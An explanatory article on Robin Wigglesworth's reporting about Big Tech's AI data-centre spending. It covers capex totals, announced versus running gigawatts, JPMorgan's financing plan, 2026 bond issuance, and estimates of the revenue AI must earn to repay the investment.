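# Robin Wigglesworth on Big Tech's AI Spending and Whether It Can Pay

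## What has Wigglesworth written about the data-centre boom, and how large is it?

Robin Wigglesworth is a financial journalist who has edited FT Alphaville, the Financial Times's blog for market professionals, since 2022. He writes about markets and their history, and his book *Trillions* (2021) is a history of the index fund. Since late 2025 he has also written about the money a few American technology companies are spending on data centres for artificial intelligence, which are buildings full of specialised chips for training AI models and running them for customers. That spending has grown so fast that investors and economists disagree about whether AI can ever earn it back.

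Wigglesworth's earliest recorded article on the subject, "How many 'bragawatts' have the hyperscalers announced so far?", appeared on 4 November 2025 and covers the scale of the building plans and the electricity they would need. On 11 November he wrote about JPMorgan's forecast of how the industry would pay for the construction, and on 5 May 2026 he appeared on Unhedged, an FT podcast, to discuss the spending.

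### Capex, cash and gigawatts

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centres on a very large scale. The four biggest spenders are Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta, and some counts add Oracle and others.

Capex reduces profits gradually, because accountants spread an asset's cost over its useful life. The yearly charge is called depreciation. If a company pays $10bn upfront for servers that it expects to use for five years, its reported profit falls by $2bn a year. During a building boom, profits therefore look stronger than the cash position. Analysts get round this by looking at operating cash flow, the cash a business generates from its operations before capex. A company with $100bn of operating cash flow and $80bn of capex can cover that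 spending from its operations. If capex rises to $120bn, it must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

The industry measures a data centre by the electrical power it can draw, because floor space and chip counts go out of date quickly. Electricity also limits how much equipment a site can run, whatever its owner can afford. The usual unit is the gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, enough for about 750,000 to 1m homes according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). By 2027, a single rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could have a peak demand equal to that of 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

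The unit is inexact because some counts cover only the computing equipment and others the whole site, including cooling and power conversion. Two accurate figures for the same building can therefore differ by a fifth or more. In *Powering AI*, the Barclays analysts Thompson, Greenberg and colleagues allow 1.2 watts at the site for every watt of computing equipment. Epoch AI, a research group, starts from the chips and multiplies their rated power by 2.5 to get the total for a site.

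### What the four largest companies spend

CUDO Compute, a seller of cloud computing, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $250bn in 2024, up 62% on the year before, which implies about $154bn for 2023. For 2025, Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, gives roughly $380bn by adding up what the four companies told investors that October. CUDO Compute's later figure for 2025 is above $400bn. By May 2026, Galileo Research (2026) put the four companies on course to spend about $725bn that year, up 77%.

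| Year | Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $154bn | Worked back from the 2024 growth rate that CUDO Compute gives |
| 2024 | over $250bn | CUDO Compute |
| 2025 | about $380bn, later over $400bn | Company guidance in Storm; later total from CUDO Compute |
| 2026 | about $725bn | Full-year estimate of May 2026 from Galileo Research |

By these figures, the four companies' spending has grown nearly fivefold in three years, to about $2bn a day. The totals cover all capex, including some things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

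Forecasters have struggled to keep up with the spending. CUDO Compute cites a Goldman Sachs projection that hyperscalers would spend $1.15tn from 2025 to 2027, but the 2025 total and the 2026 estimate together exceed $1.1tn, which leaves almost nothing for 2027. BloombergNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed* reports that analysts who follow the 14 largest listed data-centre developers raised their estimates of spending in the 2027 financial year by 56% between August 2025 and February 2026.

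Other estimates for 2026 are higher or lower, mostly because they cover different companies or were made at different dates. IET's *Finite resources could cause a data centre crunch in 2026* gives a figure of almost $700bn, which covers only the AI-related capex of five companies, including Oracle. Data Centre News (2026) cites the research firm Exponential View's estimate of around $850bn, which also counts "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Much of the apparent doubling from $380bn in 2025 to $850bn in 2026 therefore comes from including more companies.

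### The "bragawatts" article of 4 November 2025

Capex is money that companies have paid or have told shareholders they will pay. Announced power capacity, the subject of Wigglesworth's first article, is much less firm because it can include "bragawatts", which are gigawatts that someone has boasted about but may never build.

The word "bragawatts" predates both Wigglesworth's use of it and the AI boom. People in the energy industry were using it more than a decade ago for solar and wind projects that had no chance of going ahead, according to The Star's *How do you measure AI firms' gargantuan energy plans?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. In 2025 Waldemar Szlezak, head of infrastructure at the private equity firm KKR, applied it to AI in a Financial Times column that urged investors to look at the state of the power grid. Executives have since used it to disparage competitors'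 projects while insisting that their own are real. In the same New York Times piece, Brad Gastwirth, a researcher at the supply-chain firm Circular Technology, lists as warning signs a headline figure of a gigawatt or more and a developer that has not yet secured any land.

Storm cites the article and repeats its argument about electricity, but leaves out its total of announced gigawatts and its cost estimate. He cites Wigglesworth, with the date 4 November, for a projection of 122GW of new capacity between 2026 and 2030, but that projection is JPMorgan's, and his link is the one he uses elsewhere for the 11 November article.

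Barclays made a comparable count in 2025 and arrived at up to 46GW, enough for about 44m American homes, at a building cost of $2.5tn, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Thompson and colleagues, who did the counting, included only large AI projects in the United States. They traced at least 30GW to the hyperscalers, Elon Musk's company xAI and Stargate, the building programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Most of their figures cover only computing equipment, so by their own ratio the sites would need more than 54GW from power stations.

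Even this carefully compiled list mixes announcements with inference, and the analysts wrote that sorting out "what is real vs. speculative is a full-time job". Amazon had said that it expected to double its capacity by 2027. The analysts took that to mean about 18GW of additions and assumed that 70% would be in the United States, so they listed about 13GW. Meta had announced up to 7GW across three projects, but the analysts thought 4GW by 2030 was more likely.

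The implied price per gigawatt varies less than the total capacity. Barclays' figures work out at about $54bn per gigawatt. OpenAI's plan to spend $1.4tn on 30GW, which Storm also reports, comes to $47bn, and JPMorgan's range of $5tn to $7tn for 122GW comes to between $41bn and $57bn. Around $50bn per gigawatt is a reasonable rule of thumb. OpenAI later cut its $1.4tn target to $600bn, according to the New York Times piece. At the plan's original price per gigawatt, $600bn would pay for about 13GW instead of 30GW.

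### Why AI's demand for power troubles a grid

Wigglesworth's doubts about electricity, as Storm relays them, concerned how sharply data centres' demand fluctuates as well as how much they use. He quoted a technical post from October 2025 in which engineers at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, describe how a data centre draws power while training a model. Thousands of chips calculate intensely for a moment, stop to exchange results, then start again, almost perfectly in sync. A rack's power draw can jump from about 30% of its maximum to 100% and back within milliseconds. Across a whole data hall, demand can rise or fall by hundreds of megawatts in seconds.

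An ordinary data centre avoids this because its machines do unrelated jobs, so the rises and falls in their power use largely cancel out. Suppose a hall has 1,000 racks, each drawing 30 kilowatts half the time and 100 kilowatts the other half. If the racks switch independently, the hall draws about 65 megawatts and typically varies by only about 1 megawatt, because random variation in the total grows with the square root of the number of racks. If they switch together, the hall's power use swings between 30 and 100 megawatts.

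A grid copes badly with such a customer because it stores very little energy, so operators have to keep generation equal to consumption from moment to moment. When demand jumps, the generators slow slightly and the frequency of the current falls; when demand drops, they speed up and it rises. The heavy spinning parts of turbines absorb small shocks, but power stations need seconds or minutes to change their output, and by then the load may have swung back. A regular pulse can be worse than a single jolt because generators and long transmission lines tend to oscillate at certain frequencies. A load that pulses near one of those frequencies can build up an oscillation across a wide area, as well-timed pushes drive a swing higher. Equipment then disconnects to prevent damage, which upsets the balance further.

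Data centres have already disturbed grids in a different way, by suddenly ceasing to draw power from them. DCD Magazine's *A French revolution* describes an incident in Fairfax County, Virginia, in which an equipment fault led a group of data centres to switch to backup generators all at once. The grid operator and the local utility had to cut generation quickly to prevent a surge that might have caused blackouts across the state. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that lights flickered from Washington to Chicago when a data centre dropped off the same regional grid. Both incidents are evidence of how sensitive the grid is to big customers, but we can learn little from them about the rhythm of training.

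Storm's view that the swings are a major obstacle to further growth seems too strong. Nvidia's engineers were promoting a new power design for data centres, and they complained that today's designs force builders to size components for the peak instead of the average, which adds expense and takes up space. Some developers plan to put solar plants and gas storage on their own sites, according to The Decoder. Such measures make a gigawatt of capacity more expensive and slower to connect to the grid, but it can still be built.

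Delay may be the more serious problem. 404 Media reports that a new AI data centre can be running in a year, while new energy infrastructure can take a decade. According to Storm, Mitsubishi told customers in 2025 that gas turbines ordered then would not arrive until 2030. CUDO Compute reports that nearly 100 megawatts of newly built data centres in Santa Clara, California, stand empty while they wait for a power connection.

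### Announced capacity and running capacity in 2026

About a twelfth of the data-centre capacity that companies have announced is running, according to the title of FXStreet's *148 gigawatts announced, 12 running* (2026), published in September. Epoch AI's estimate of running capacity is higher and probably more reliable, because Epoch AI bases it on chip sales and explains its method. Its researchers took the number of AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold by the end of 2025, multiplied it by each chip's rated power and added the overhead for the rest of the site. Running all the chips would take about 30GW, close to the peak demand of New York State.

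That figure is closer to an upper limit than a measurement. It assumes that every chip is installed and running at full power, and part of the last quarter's sales is extrapolated. It also covers the whole world, including chips in older or smaller buildings that a list of announced campuses might miss. Even so, 30GW is only a fifth of 148GW.

Sources disagree on how much of the announced capacity is under construction. *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, from the AI critic Ed Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, cites a tally of US projects in which developers had disclosed 241GW by the end of 2025 and were actively working on 33% of it, or about 80GW. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that only about 5GW of the roughly 12GW due to open in the United States in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks building sites from satellite images, rejects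 that estimate as several times too low. It found that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5GW themselves, excluding what outside developers were building for them.

Despite their tone, the two sides partly agree. The tally in Zitron's newsletter attributes much of the planned capacity to new developers with a few enormous, speculative projects, and SemiAnalysis says such projects distort Sightline's numbers. The mocking term "bragawatt" therefore suits inexperienced developers and OpenAI, whose target is shrinking, better than the hyperscalers named in Wigglesworth's title.

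At $50bn per gigawatt, the $725bn of capital spending that the four companies expect in 2026 would pay for about 14GW if all of it went into AI data centres. At that rate, Barclays' 46GW would take them a little over three years, which is ambitious but conceivable, and the 148GW would take about ten.

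## Who would finance the spending, and what were investors assuming?

The four companies could not quickly pay for all the announced capacity, and much of it belongs to developers with far less money. Wigglesworth's article of 11 November 2025 covers how the industry would raise the rest of the money. Its headline calls the build-out "an extraordinary and sustained capital markets event", a phrase from a report by JPMorgan's credit strategists. Llewellyn-Smith's *AI to the moon* reproduces the passage containing it.

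JPMorgan published its report on 10 November, according to InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025), so its funding figures can only have appeared in the later article, not on 4 November, the date Storm gives. Storm correctly cites the later article for another JPMorgan figure, the $650bn of annual revenue that AI would need for a 10% return. He attributes no opinion on the funding plan to Wigglesworth, so the plan's forecasts and warnings should be attributed only to JPMorgan.

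### JPMorgan's plan for raising $5tn

The strategists, led by Tarek Hamid, set out how the industry might pay for the 122GW. In the passage that Llewellyn-Smith reproduces, the bank estimates the cost at "over $5 trillion", while the $7tn at the top of the usual range comes from a consultant. Storm puts the yearly need at about $700bn in 2026 and more than $1.4tn in 2030. If the need rose evenly between those years, the total would be $5.25tn, which fits the bank's estimate.

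JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers themselves to provide the largest share of the money. Investment-grade bonds, issued by borrowers that rating agencies consider unlikely to default, would raise about $1.5tn. Leveraged finance, meaning high-yield or "junk" bonds and loans to companies with weaker credit, would supply about $150bn. Securitisations, which are bonds backed by income from assets such as data-centre leases, would add up to $40bn a year. That left a gap of $1.4tn, which the strategists thought governments and private credit could help fill. Private credit consists of loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers.

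Cash flow alone would not cover the spending because the companies were already using most of it. InvestmentNews reports that hyperscalers were putting $500bn of their $700bn in annual operating income into capex. Even the full $700bn a year would total only $3.5tn over five years. Their profits would probably grow, but they also owe taxes and pay dividends. Some of the most ambitious builders have no operating income to draw on. OpenAI, for example, was losing money when it committed to spending $1.4tn.

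Morgan Stanley had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier. Its analysts expected almost $3tn of spending on data centres by 2029, according to the FT, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Data center facts of the day* (2025). Big Tech's capex would cover $1.4tn, and outside investors and developers would have to provide the other $1.5tn.

JPMorgan thought that hyperscalers' cash and the investment-grade bond market could probably cover 2026 on their own, but that the needs of 2030 would exceed what existing markets could provide. Even financially sound companies can run short of buyers for their bonds, because funds spread their risk by limiting how much debt they hold from any one company.

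### What buyers of the shares and bonds had to believe

Investors rarely state their assumptions, so these are inferences from what they bought. Anyone who bought shares for the profits AI would bring had to believe that customers would pay more for computing than it cost to provide, and that the money would arrive in time. Storm argues that the chips could be economically obsolete within two or three years, in which case revenue in the 2030s would come too late for equipment installed in 2026. Shareholders also needed the borrowers' existing businesses, such as advertising and online retail, to stay profitable enough to support the companies until the AI revenue arrived.

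Bondholders need much less to go right than shareholders do, because they care mainly about whether the borrower will survive. Suppose a company earns $100bn a year from advertising and borrows $30bn at 5% to build data centres, so it owes $1.5bn a year in interest. If the data centres earn nothing, the advertising business can still pay the interest and repay the loan, but the shareholders own a company that has wasted $30bn. If the data centres earn $10bn a year, the bondholders still get $1.5bn and the shareholders keep the rest.

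Storm recounts that Meta reported record revenue on 29 October 2025, but its shares fell 11% because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would increase AI spending "aggressively". That month Meta also sold $30bn of bonds, which attracted the largest order book in the history of the investment-grade market. Order books exaggerate demand, since investors who expect to receive only part of their order tend to ask for more. Even so, the contrast suggests that lenders trusted Meta's advertising profits while shareholders doubted that the extra spending would pay. The bonds' popularity is therefore weak evidence that investors expected AI to earn a good return.

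Lenders to a single project have less protection. Estrada (2026) reports in *What bubble?* that in June 2026 loans covered on average more than 85% of a project's cost, and sometimes more than 90%. If a data centre costs $100m and its owner borrows $85m, a 15% fall in its value wipes out the owner's stake, and any further fall exposes the lender to losses. Unless a stronger company has guaranteed the debt, the lender needs the tenant to keep paying rent, so it must share some of the shareholder's optimism about demand.

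Storm reports that more than half of the fund managers Bank of America surveyed in November 2025 thought AI shares were already in a bubble. Some presumably held the shares anyway, because they had to match an index or hoped to sell before prices fell.

### How much the industry borrowed in 2026

Borrowing grew faster than JPMorgan had predicted. The bank had forecast $300bn of investment-grade bonds for AI data centres in 2026, nearly a fifth of that market, according to The Star's *Data-centre boom to dip into every debt market*. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of about $368bn by late November, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same borrowers.

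The hyperscalers accounted for much of the increase. *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* (Jackson and Liu, 2026), an analysis from JPMorgan's asset-management arm, puts their bond sales at $17bn in 2024 and $109bn in 2025. For 2026, the figures in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) add up to about $229bn by the end of November. Amazon borrowed $99bn of that and Alphabet $80bn, each partly in foreign currencies, while Meta and Oracle borrowed $25bn each. Microsoft sold no bonds.

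Broader counts include junk bonds, loans and other borrowers. EconoTimes gives one estimate of $599bn for the year so far and a Federal Reserve figure of more than $680bn by October, but warns that their definitions differ. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the Fed's report, cites Fed figures showing that computing-related borrowers issued about 31% of investment-grade corporate bonds outside the financial sector in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023.

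Even these totals leave out large obligations. A company that leases an unfinished data centre commits to years of rent, but the commitment does not appear as debt on its balance sheet until the lease begins. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that seven companies have about $3tn of off-balance-sheet commitments. According to EconoTimes, more than $1tn of this is leases that have yet to begin, and more than $2tn is guarantees and contracts. Adding the $3tn to the companies' debt would exaggerate their burden, because the figure includes payments due many years from now at full value and some of the guarantees may never cost anything. But the guarantees mean that a hyperscaler could have to pay a weaker company's bills in a downturn, when its own revenue might also be falling.

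### JPMorgan's revised plan

In June 2026 Hamid's team raised its estimate of the total cost from $5.1tn to $5.5tn. The Chinese news report *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (金融界, 2026) gives the new breakdown.

| Source of money, 2026–2030 | November 2025 plan | June 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds | $1.5tn | $2.1tn |
| Leveraged finance | $150bn | $350bn |
| Securitisations and similar products | up to $200bn | $300bn |
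| Private credit and other alternative sources | $1.4tn | $1.4tn |
| Companies' own cash and new shares | about $1.85tn, by subtraction | $1.4tn |
| Total | $5.1tn | about $5.5tn |

The mix of funding changed more than the total. If all the alternative sources are counted as debt, debt's share rose from just under two-thirds to about three-quarters, or $4.1tn. JPMorgan now expected roughly $450bn less from the companies' cash and new shares. The amount that public markets could not supply was still $1.4tn after seven months of record borrowing, so the bank was no closer to identifying who would provide it.

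Estrada reports that analysts saw the heavier borrowing as a strategic choice, because companies could borrow cheaply now and pay down the debt later. That may be true of 2026, but it is less convincing for 2027, when JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers to spend more than $1.1tn on capex and generate just over $900bn of operating cash flow. They would have to raise the remaining $200bn or so from lenders or investors, whatever the interest rate.

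### How much of the cash flow capex absorbs

The hyperscalers' capex was therefore about 70% of their operating income in late 2025 and was forecast to reach about 120% of their operating cash flow in 2027. The two measures differ slightly, but capex is clearly taking a larger share. Saxena (2026) reports in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* that the research firm Arete expected the four largest companies to spend nearly all of their operating cash flow on capex that year. Arete also projected $1.8tn of capex through 2028, about $600bn more than the companies would generate in cash. With $725bn expected in 2026 alone, the $1.8tn looks too low for three years and may cover only 2027 and 2028.

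How long the shortfall lasts depends on when capex growth slows. Brill, who manages bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, also expects a shortfall of about $200bn in 2027, but thinks the companies will generate spare cash again by 2029. In July 2026, UBS forecast capex of $673bn for the year, followed by growth of 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026). That implies capex of about $840bn in 2027, which JPMorgan's forecast of operating cash flow would cover. The companies could therefore need about $200bn from outside that year or nothing, depending on whose capex forecast is right. Forecasters had been underestimating capex for two years.

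Brill is reassured by the companies' earnings. Their debt has grown by $365bn since the end of 2024, and their annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) by $323bn. By that measure, they could repay the new debt with little more than one year of the extra earnings. But EBITDA excludes the cost of assets wearing out, which is large for companies buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

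### What lenders charged

A bond's spread is the extra yield it pays over a government bond of similar maturity, usually measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Technology companies used to pay smaller spreads than the average investment-grade borrower, but Jackson and Liu found that they were paying larger ones by August 2026. Investors had singled out technology companies, since spreads across the whole investment-grade market barely moved. In late November, Brill still put the market's spread in the high 70s of basis points.

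Demand for new bonds weakened too. In February 2026 Alphabet sold £1bn of 100-year bonds, and buyers, led by pension funds and insurers, ordered nearly ten times that amount. In the first half of the year, orders for hyperscalers' US bond sales averaged 3.5 to 4.5 times the amount on offer. Jackson and Liu report that orders at the first surprise sale of the second half were only 1.4 times the amount on offer.

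JPMorgan's analysts interpreted the weakness as a dispute over price and estimated that hyperscalers could still issue another $1.7tn of investment-grade debt, according to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). JPMorgan has an interest in that conclusion because it earns fees from arranging bond sales, but the arithmetic supports it for the strongest borrowers. An extra half a percentage point of interest on $30bn of bonds costs $150m a year, which is a small sum for Meta or Amazon. A data-centre developer that has borrowed 90% of a project's cost is much less able to absorb higher interest.

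### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

Investors drew the same distinction between strong and weak companies when AI-linked shares fell sharply on 5 November 2026. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that day that the Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2tn in market value. Nvidia was down 9%, its rival AMD 15%, and CoreWeave, a neocloud, 12%. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft lost only 2% to 2.5%.

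The immediate cause of the sell-off was the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which made investors fear that the party would slow the construction of data centres. UBS estimated that pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller companies to raise money, and investors were worried about returns on AI spending. The sell-off therefore reflected doubts about timing and finance at least as much as doubts about customer demand for AI. Construction delays reduce Nvidia's sales but let hyperscalers keep more of their cash.

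Borrowers worldwide issued $80bn of AI-related debt in the first 29 days of November 2026, more than in any other month that year except June, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). Investment-grade companies have issued most of the year's total, and the largest of them could repay their debt from their other businesses even if AI earned less than expected.

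## How much revenue would the spending have to earn?

Repaying the debt is easier than earning a good return on the whole investment. In their report of 10 November 2025, JPMorgan's strategists estimated that the industry would need about $650bn of revenue a year "into perpetuity" to earn a 10% return on the AI investment they had modelled through 2030. Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* quotes the passage. Wigglesworth reported the figure the next day. Storm cites his article for the figure but does not attribute to him any opinion on whether AI could earn that much.

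### JPMorgan's $650bn a year

The strategists illustrated the $650bn a year as an extra $34.72 a month from every iPhone user, or $180 a month from every Netflix subscriber. The first is about $417 a year per iPhone user, which would require 1.56bn users, close to the Tom's Hardware figure of about 1.5bn. The second would require 301m subscribers, which is also consistent with Netflix's actual subscriber count.

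Businesses and governments would buy much of the AI, so phone owners are a poor guide to who would pay. Corporate software spending is a better comparison. J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which repeated the $650bn figure in January 2026, says large firms spend roughly $1,000 to $3,500 per employee on software each year. Even at $3,500, $650bn equals the entire software budget for 186m employees, more people than work in the United States.

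Employers could find some of the money by cutting other technology spending. That would help a company that sells only AI more than it would help Microsoft, which also sells much of the software its customers might give up. About 60% of firms expect to expand their AI budgets significantly, but J.P. Morgan Asset Management leaves open how much of the increase will be new money.

### Sequoia's $200bn and $600bn questions

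Two years before JPMorgan's report, David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia, worked out the required revenue in a simpler way. In *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, he started from Nvidia's sales of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, which he expected to reach at least $50bn a year. He doubled this to $100bn because every dollar spent on a GPU required roughly another dollar for the energy to run it. He then doubled it again, to $200bn, so that the businesses using the chips could earn a 50% margin after paying for computing.

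Cahn repeated the calculation in June 2024 in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*. Nvidia's forecast sales had tripled to about $150bn a year, so the data centres would cost $300bn and their users would need to earn $600bn in revenue. He has since published two more updates.

| Date | Nvidia's yearly data-centre sales (implied) | Cost including the rest of the data centre | Required revenue |
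|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50bn | $100bn | $200bn |
| June 2024 | $150bn | $300bn | $600bn |
| June 2025 | $210bn | $420bn | $840bn |
| July 2026 | $375bn | $750bn | $1.5tn |

To estimate the revenue gap, the difference between the required revenue and what AI brings in, Cahn assumed generous sales figures. In 2023 he assumed AI revenue of $10bn a year each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, $5bn each for six other companies, including Oracle and Tesla, and $1bn for OpenAI. These add up to $71bn, and he put the gap at more than $125bn. In 2024 he kept the assumptions, added a few more companies and arrived at a gap of $500bn, so he must have assumed total AI revenue of about $100bn. Actual sales were far smaller. OpenAI, which had most of the AI revenue at the time, was earning $3.4bn a year.

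This subtraction compares the $600bn that one year's chips must earn over their whole working lives with $100bn of revenue from a single year. The comparison would be fair if spending were steady. If chips last five years and companies buy the same number every year, five years' worth of chips are running at once, each earning a fifth of its lifetime requirement annually, so the industry needs $600bn every year. In 2024, though, purchases were growing so quickly that most of the chips in use came from earlier, smaller orders. The $500bn gap therefore overstated what AI had to earn that year, although it was a reasonable warning about later years if companies kept buying at that rate.

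### The 2026 update

In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) checks his result by doubling the hyperscalers' expected data-centre capex of about $750bn, which also gives $1.5tn. This is only modest support, because much of that capex goes to Nvidia. Goldman Sachs's similar estimate of $765bn of AI capex for 2026 is also based on forecasts of Nvidia's sales. Cahn then adds up the revenue required for every year since ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and gets roughly $3tn.

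In the news article *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*, Fernholz confuses these totals, giving $1.5tn as Cahn's figure for infrastructure spending in 2026, which is twice the real amount. The $1.5tn is the revenue that 2026's spending would require, and the $3tn is the revenue that about four years of spending would require.

Cahn's method has also become more lenient. In 2023 the first doubling covered energy. By 2026 it covered the rest of the construction cost instead, so electricity has to come out of the 50% margin. The cloud company and the seller of the AI product now share that margin, whereas in 2023 he gave all of it to the chips' user and noted that a profit for the cloud company would raise the total. He also expects the method to increasingly underestimate the required revenue, because memory has become much more expensive and companies are buying more non-Nvidia AI chips.

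### Putting the two totals on the same footing

Cahn's $1.5tn and JPMorgan's $650bn cannot be compared directly. JPMorgan's figure is the annual revenue needed from everything the industry builds through 2030. Cahn's is the total revenue needed, over several years, to pay for what companies buy in a single year. If the equipment bought in 2026 lasts five years, it has to bring in an average of $300bn a year.

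Applying Cahn's method to JPMorgan's $5tn of investment gives a fairer comparison. The method doubles the cost, so the investment would have to earn $10tn in revenue over the equipment's life, or $2tn a year if the equipment lasts five years. That is about three times JPMorgan's figure of $650bn a year. At JPMorgan's rate, the industry would take more than 15 years to collect $10tn. By then it would have replaced most of the chips at least twice.

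### What chip life does to the sum

A rough calculation, separate from JPMorgan's model, shows how much the required revenue depends on the need to replace chips. A 10% return on $5tn is $500bn a year, on top of what the owners spend on electricity, staff and new chips. Suppose half of the $5tn goes on chips, as in Cahn's method, and the buildings and power equipment last forever, which is a generous assumption. The owners must then set aside enough each year to replace $2.5tn of chips when they wear out or become uncompetitive.

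| Life of the chips | Yearly cost of replacing them | 10% return on $5tn | Required revenue before running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $833bn | $500bn | $1.33tn |
| 5 years | $500bn | $500bn | $1tn |
| 6 years | $417bn | $500bn | $917bn |

Interest on the money set aside would reduce each total by less than $100bn, and running costs would add roughly the same amount back. Running 122GW of data centres at full power for a year takes about 1,070 terawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost around $85bn at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

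Storm puts the useful life of servers and networking equipment at three to five years, and PwC expects a new round of data-centre spending every four to six. A chip that runs for longer may still not earn back its cost, because newer chips push down the price of computing. In a 2024 article for Sequoia Capital, Cahn gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which promised 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor, the H100, for 25% more money. That would halve the purchase price of each unit of computing. An H100's owner would have to charge less to keep customers. The owner could keep renting the chip out as long as the income exceeded the electricity bill, but might never recover the purchase price.

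A shortage of computing delays this loss of value because customers who cannot get new chips will pay well for old ones. In January 2026, J.P. Morgan Asset Management reported that hyperscalers expected supply to stay very tight all year. Three years is therefore probably too pessimistic for chips bought during the shortage. The shortage will not support the value of chips that arrive after supply catches up with demand.

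### What JPMorgan must have assumed

A 10% return on $5tn would take $500bn of JPMorgan's $650bn, leaving $150bn for all other costs. After paying $85bn for electricity, the owners would have $65bn a year, enough to replace $2.5tn of chips about once every 38 years. The strategists cannot have meant that, so they may have counted revenue after some of the costs, or applied the 10% to an investment smaller than $5tn. Or they may have left out replacement and treated the data centres as a permanent asset, like land, which would fit the phrase "into perpetuity".

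If $650bn means ordinary sales and the investment is the full $5tn, then $650bn is the minimum revenue the spending would have to earn. If the chips last five years, sales of $650bn would leave a return of only about 1% after the costs of replacing them and of electricity.

Most other forecasters give higher figures. Storm reports that the consultancy Bain thought AI companies would need $2tn a year by 2030 and would probably fall $800bn short. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, estimates that AI must earn $1.2tn to $1.5tn a year by 2030 to support the industry's debt. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, by the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), cites Callum Williams of the *Economist*, who compared several independent estimates, including the paper's own. These put the requirement at $2.4tn to $3tn of additional revenue a year by 2030.

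Bernstein and Cummings, who believe AI is a bubble, take comfort from how close the estimates are. But they acknowledge that such estimates depend on judgements about depreciation, taxes, discount rates and how quickly revenue will grow. Analysts who start with similar capex forecasts and make similar judgements will get similar answers, and they could all be wrong. Still, JPMorgan's $650bn estimate is well below the rest, and the omission of replacement costs would explain much of the difference.

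### What AI companies earn now

OpenAI had revenue of $13bn in 2025, according to Fernholz. By that November its annualised revenue was $20bn, a figure companies usually get by multiplying a recent month's sales by 12. Anthropic has grown faster. In November 2025 it was hoping for $26bn of revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but by July 2026 Cahn was citing a rumoured annualised rate of $60bn. He thought AI tools for writing software had made it clearer how data centres could pay for themselves.

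Anthropic has since filed an S-1, the document a company submits to American regulators before selling shares to the public. Lorica (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, writes that the filing shows explosive revenue growth and improving economics, but also growing commitments to buy computing power and a dependence on coding. That dependence is a weakness for the industry too, because much of the industry's best evidence of demand comes from this one use of AI.

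Tunguz puts the annualised AI revenue of all cloud providers and AI developers at $100bn to $200bn, which is $450bn to $550bn short of JPMorgan's requirement. Revenue would have to grow by 55% a year for five years to get from $150bn to $1.35tn, the middle of his own range for 2030. Google's cloud business is growing by 82%, but the larger ones at Microsoft and Amazon are growing by 43% and 37%. Those rates include ordinary cloud services, so the AI part is probably growing faster, but it would have to keep up that pace as it became several times larger.

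Adding up the companies' AI sales also counts some money twice. Suppose a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic spends $60 of it on Amazon's cloud. Together, the two companies report $160 of revenue, but only $100 came from outside the industry, and that $100 has to cover both companies' costs and profits.

Some cloud revenue may come from AI companies' investors rather than their customers. In November 2025 Wigglesworth's blog, FT Alphaville, examined figures that Ed Zitron had obtained on OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. According to Storm's account of the figures, OpenAI spent more than $12.4bn over seven quarters running its models in Microsoft's data centres, while its revenue was at least $6.8bn. Microsoft said the numbers "aren't quite right" but did not explain why. The revenue figure is a minimum, so the shortfall may have been much smaller. If there was a shortfall, OpenAI's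 investors were paying the part of Microsoft's bills that revenue didn't cover.

### AI revenue under other names

Counting only products sold as AI leaves out a large part of what the hyperscalers gain. If a better model helps Meta choose which advertisements to show, advertisers may spend more, and Meta will report the increase as advertising revenue. Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a broader version of this argument in a 2023 reply to Cahn, which Ben's Bites recounts in *a16z investor*. He expected AI to become part of every product that contains software, so that companies could spread the cost of $50bn of GPUs across $5tn of worldwide IT spending.

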